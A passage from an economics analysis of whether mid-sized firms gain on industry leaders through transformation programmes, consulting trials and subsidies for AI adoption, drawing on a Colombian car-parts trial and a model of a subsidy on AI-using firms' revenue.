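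If all seven firms run programmes, every mid-sized firm cuts its costs but still ends up with a smaller share than it started with. In the last row, the one firm without a programme falls to 7.9%, so the programme was worth about 1.6 points of market share to each firm that ran one, though a manager who saw only the lost share could easily conclude that it had failed. The sixth premise can therefore be true in an industry where every mid-sized firm is right to transform.

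The result depends on the example's assumption that the leader has lower costs. If the leader's programme also cut its costs by 5%, every firm would return to its original share. If old systems, for example, made the leader slower than its rivals, mid-sized firms would gain on it.

By Barr's estimates, a bank like Zions would take about 35 months to reach half of its gains from AI. A programme that copies what the leader does today could finish just as the leader moves on to something else. Matching the leader's present position in three years will not be enough, because a firm has to improve faster than the leader to catch up.

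Even after a careful trial, it is hard to tell whose sales a successful firm has taken. In Colombia, firms that received group consulting sold about 30% more than the control firms, but real sales of Colombian-made car parts were flat between 2013 and 2016. Either other Colombian producers lost sales or the industry would have shrunk without the consulting. Some of the extra sales probably replaced imports, which made up 68% of the market at the start and became more expensive when the peso fell. Others were exports, since group consulting made firms more likely to sell abroad.

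A trial also overstates a programme's effect when treated firms take sales from untreated firms in the same trial. Suppose two firms each sell $100 of parts, and consulting helps one take $10 of sales from the other. The treated firm then sells 22% more than the other ($110 against $90), although the programme raised its sales by only 10% and left industry sales unchanged. This distortion was probably small in Colombia, because the trial covered only about a fifth of the country's specialised car-parts makers, which also competed with imports.

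To measure whether mid-sized firms gain on industry leaders, researchers could randomly assign consulting to whole markets instead of individual firms. For example, they could offer it to every mid-sized insurer in some regions and none in others, then compare the national leaders' market shares in the two groups. Sales that moved between mid-sized insurers in the same region would not affect the leaders' shares, but sales taken from the leaders would. The trial would need many regions and would work only in industries where customers buy locally.

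Rankings can also stay the same because market shares respond slowly to productivity. In India, competition had not forced badly managed textile firms to close, apparently because the directors of better-managed firms had too little time to expand them. A mid-sized firm in such an industry may lag behind for years without closing, and may also wait years for new customers after it improves.

### Subsidising firms that use AI

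Governments could also pay firms to use AI, instead of helping them with the change. Firooz and colleagues model a subsidy that pays every firm using AI a percentage of its revenue, with the money recovered from households. In the model, welfare is highest when the subsidy is about 3% of revenue. The gain is worth 0.35% of consumption, or about $210 a year for a household that spends $60,000.

The subsidy leads large firms that already use AI to produce more, which benefits society because firms with high markups otherwise produce too little. It also leads smaller firms to adopt AI and take sales from the leaders. A 3% subsidy lowers the top 10% of firms' share of sales but raises the average markup. It also raises productivity, but at much higher rates productivity eventually falls as less productive firms gain sales.

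When firms in the model can improve AI with their own data, the best subsidy rate rises to 4%. Firooz and colleagues explain that a larger subsidy then encourages production at big, data-rich firms, which make the best use of AI. The subsidy is therefore designed to raise total output, not to help smaller firms catch up, although it lowers concentration.

The real benefit could be much smaller than in the model, which assumes that the government can raise money for the subsidy without discouraging work or investment. Firms that use AI employ about a third of workers in the model, so if they also make about a third of sales, the subsidy costs about 1% of all sales. If each dollar of tax cost the economy another 30 cents, the extra cost would be about 0.3% of sales, nearly as much as the whole gain in the model.

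A subsidy of 3% of revenue would come to about $5.3 billion a year for JPMorgan Chase and $102 million for Zions. Because the rate is the same, neither would gain on the other. In the build-or-rent example, the subsidy would lower the revenue at which renting AI pays for itself from $20 million to $5 million, which would help many small firms start using AI. But it would add 3% to the gains from both renting and building, so the revenue at which building beats renting would stay at $480 million. A mid-sized firm that already rents its AI would be no closer to a leader that builds its own.
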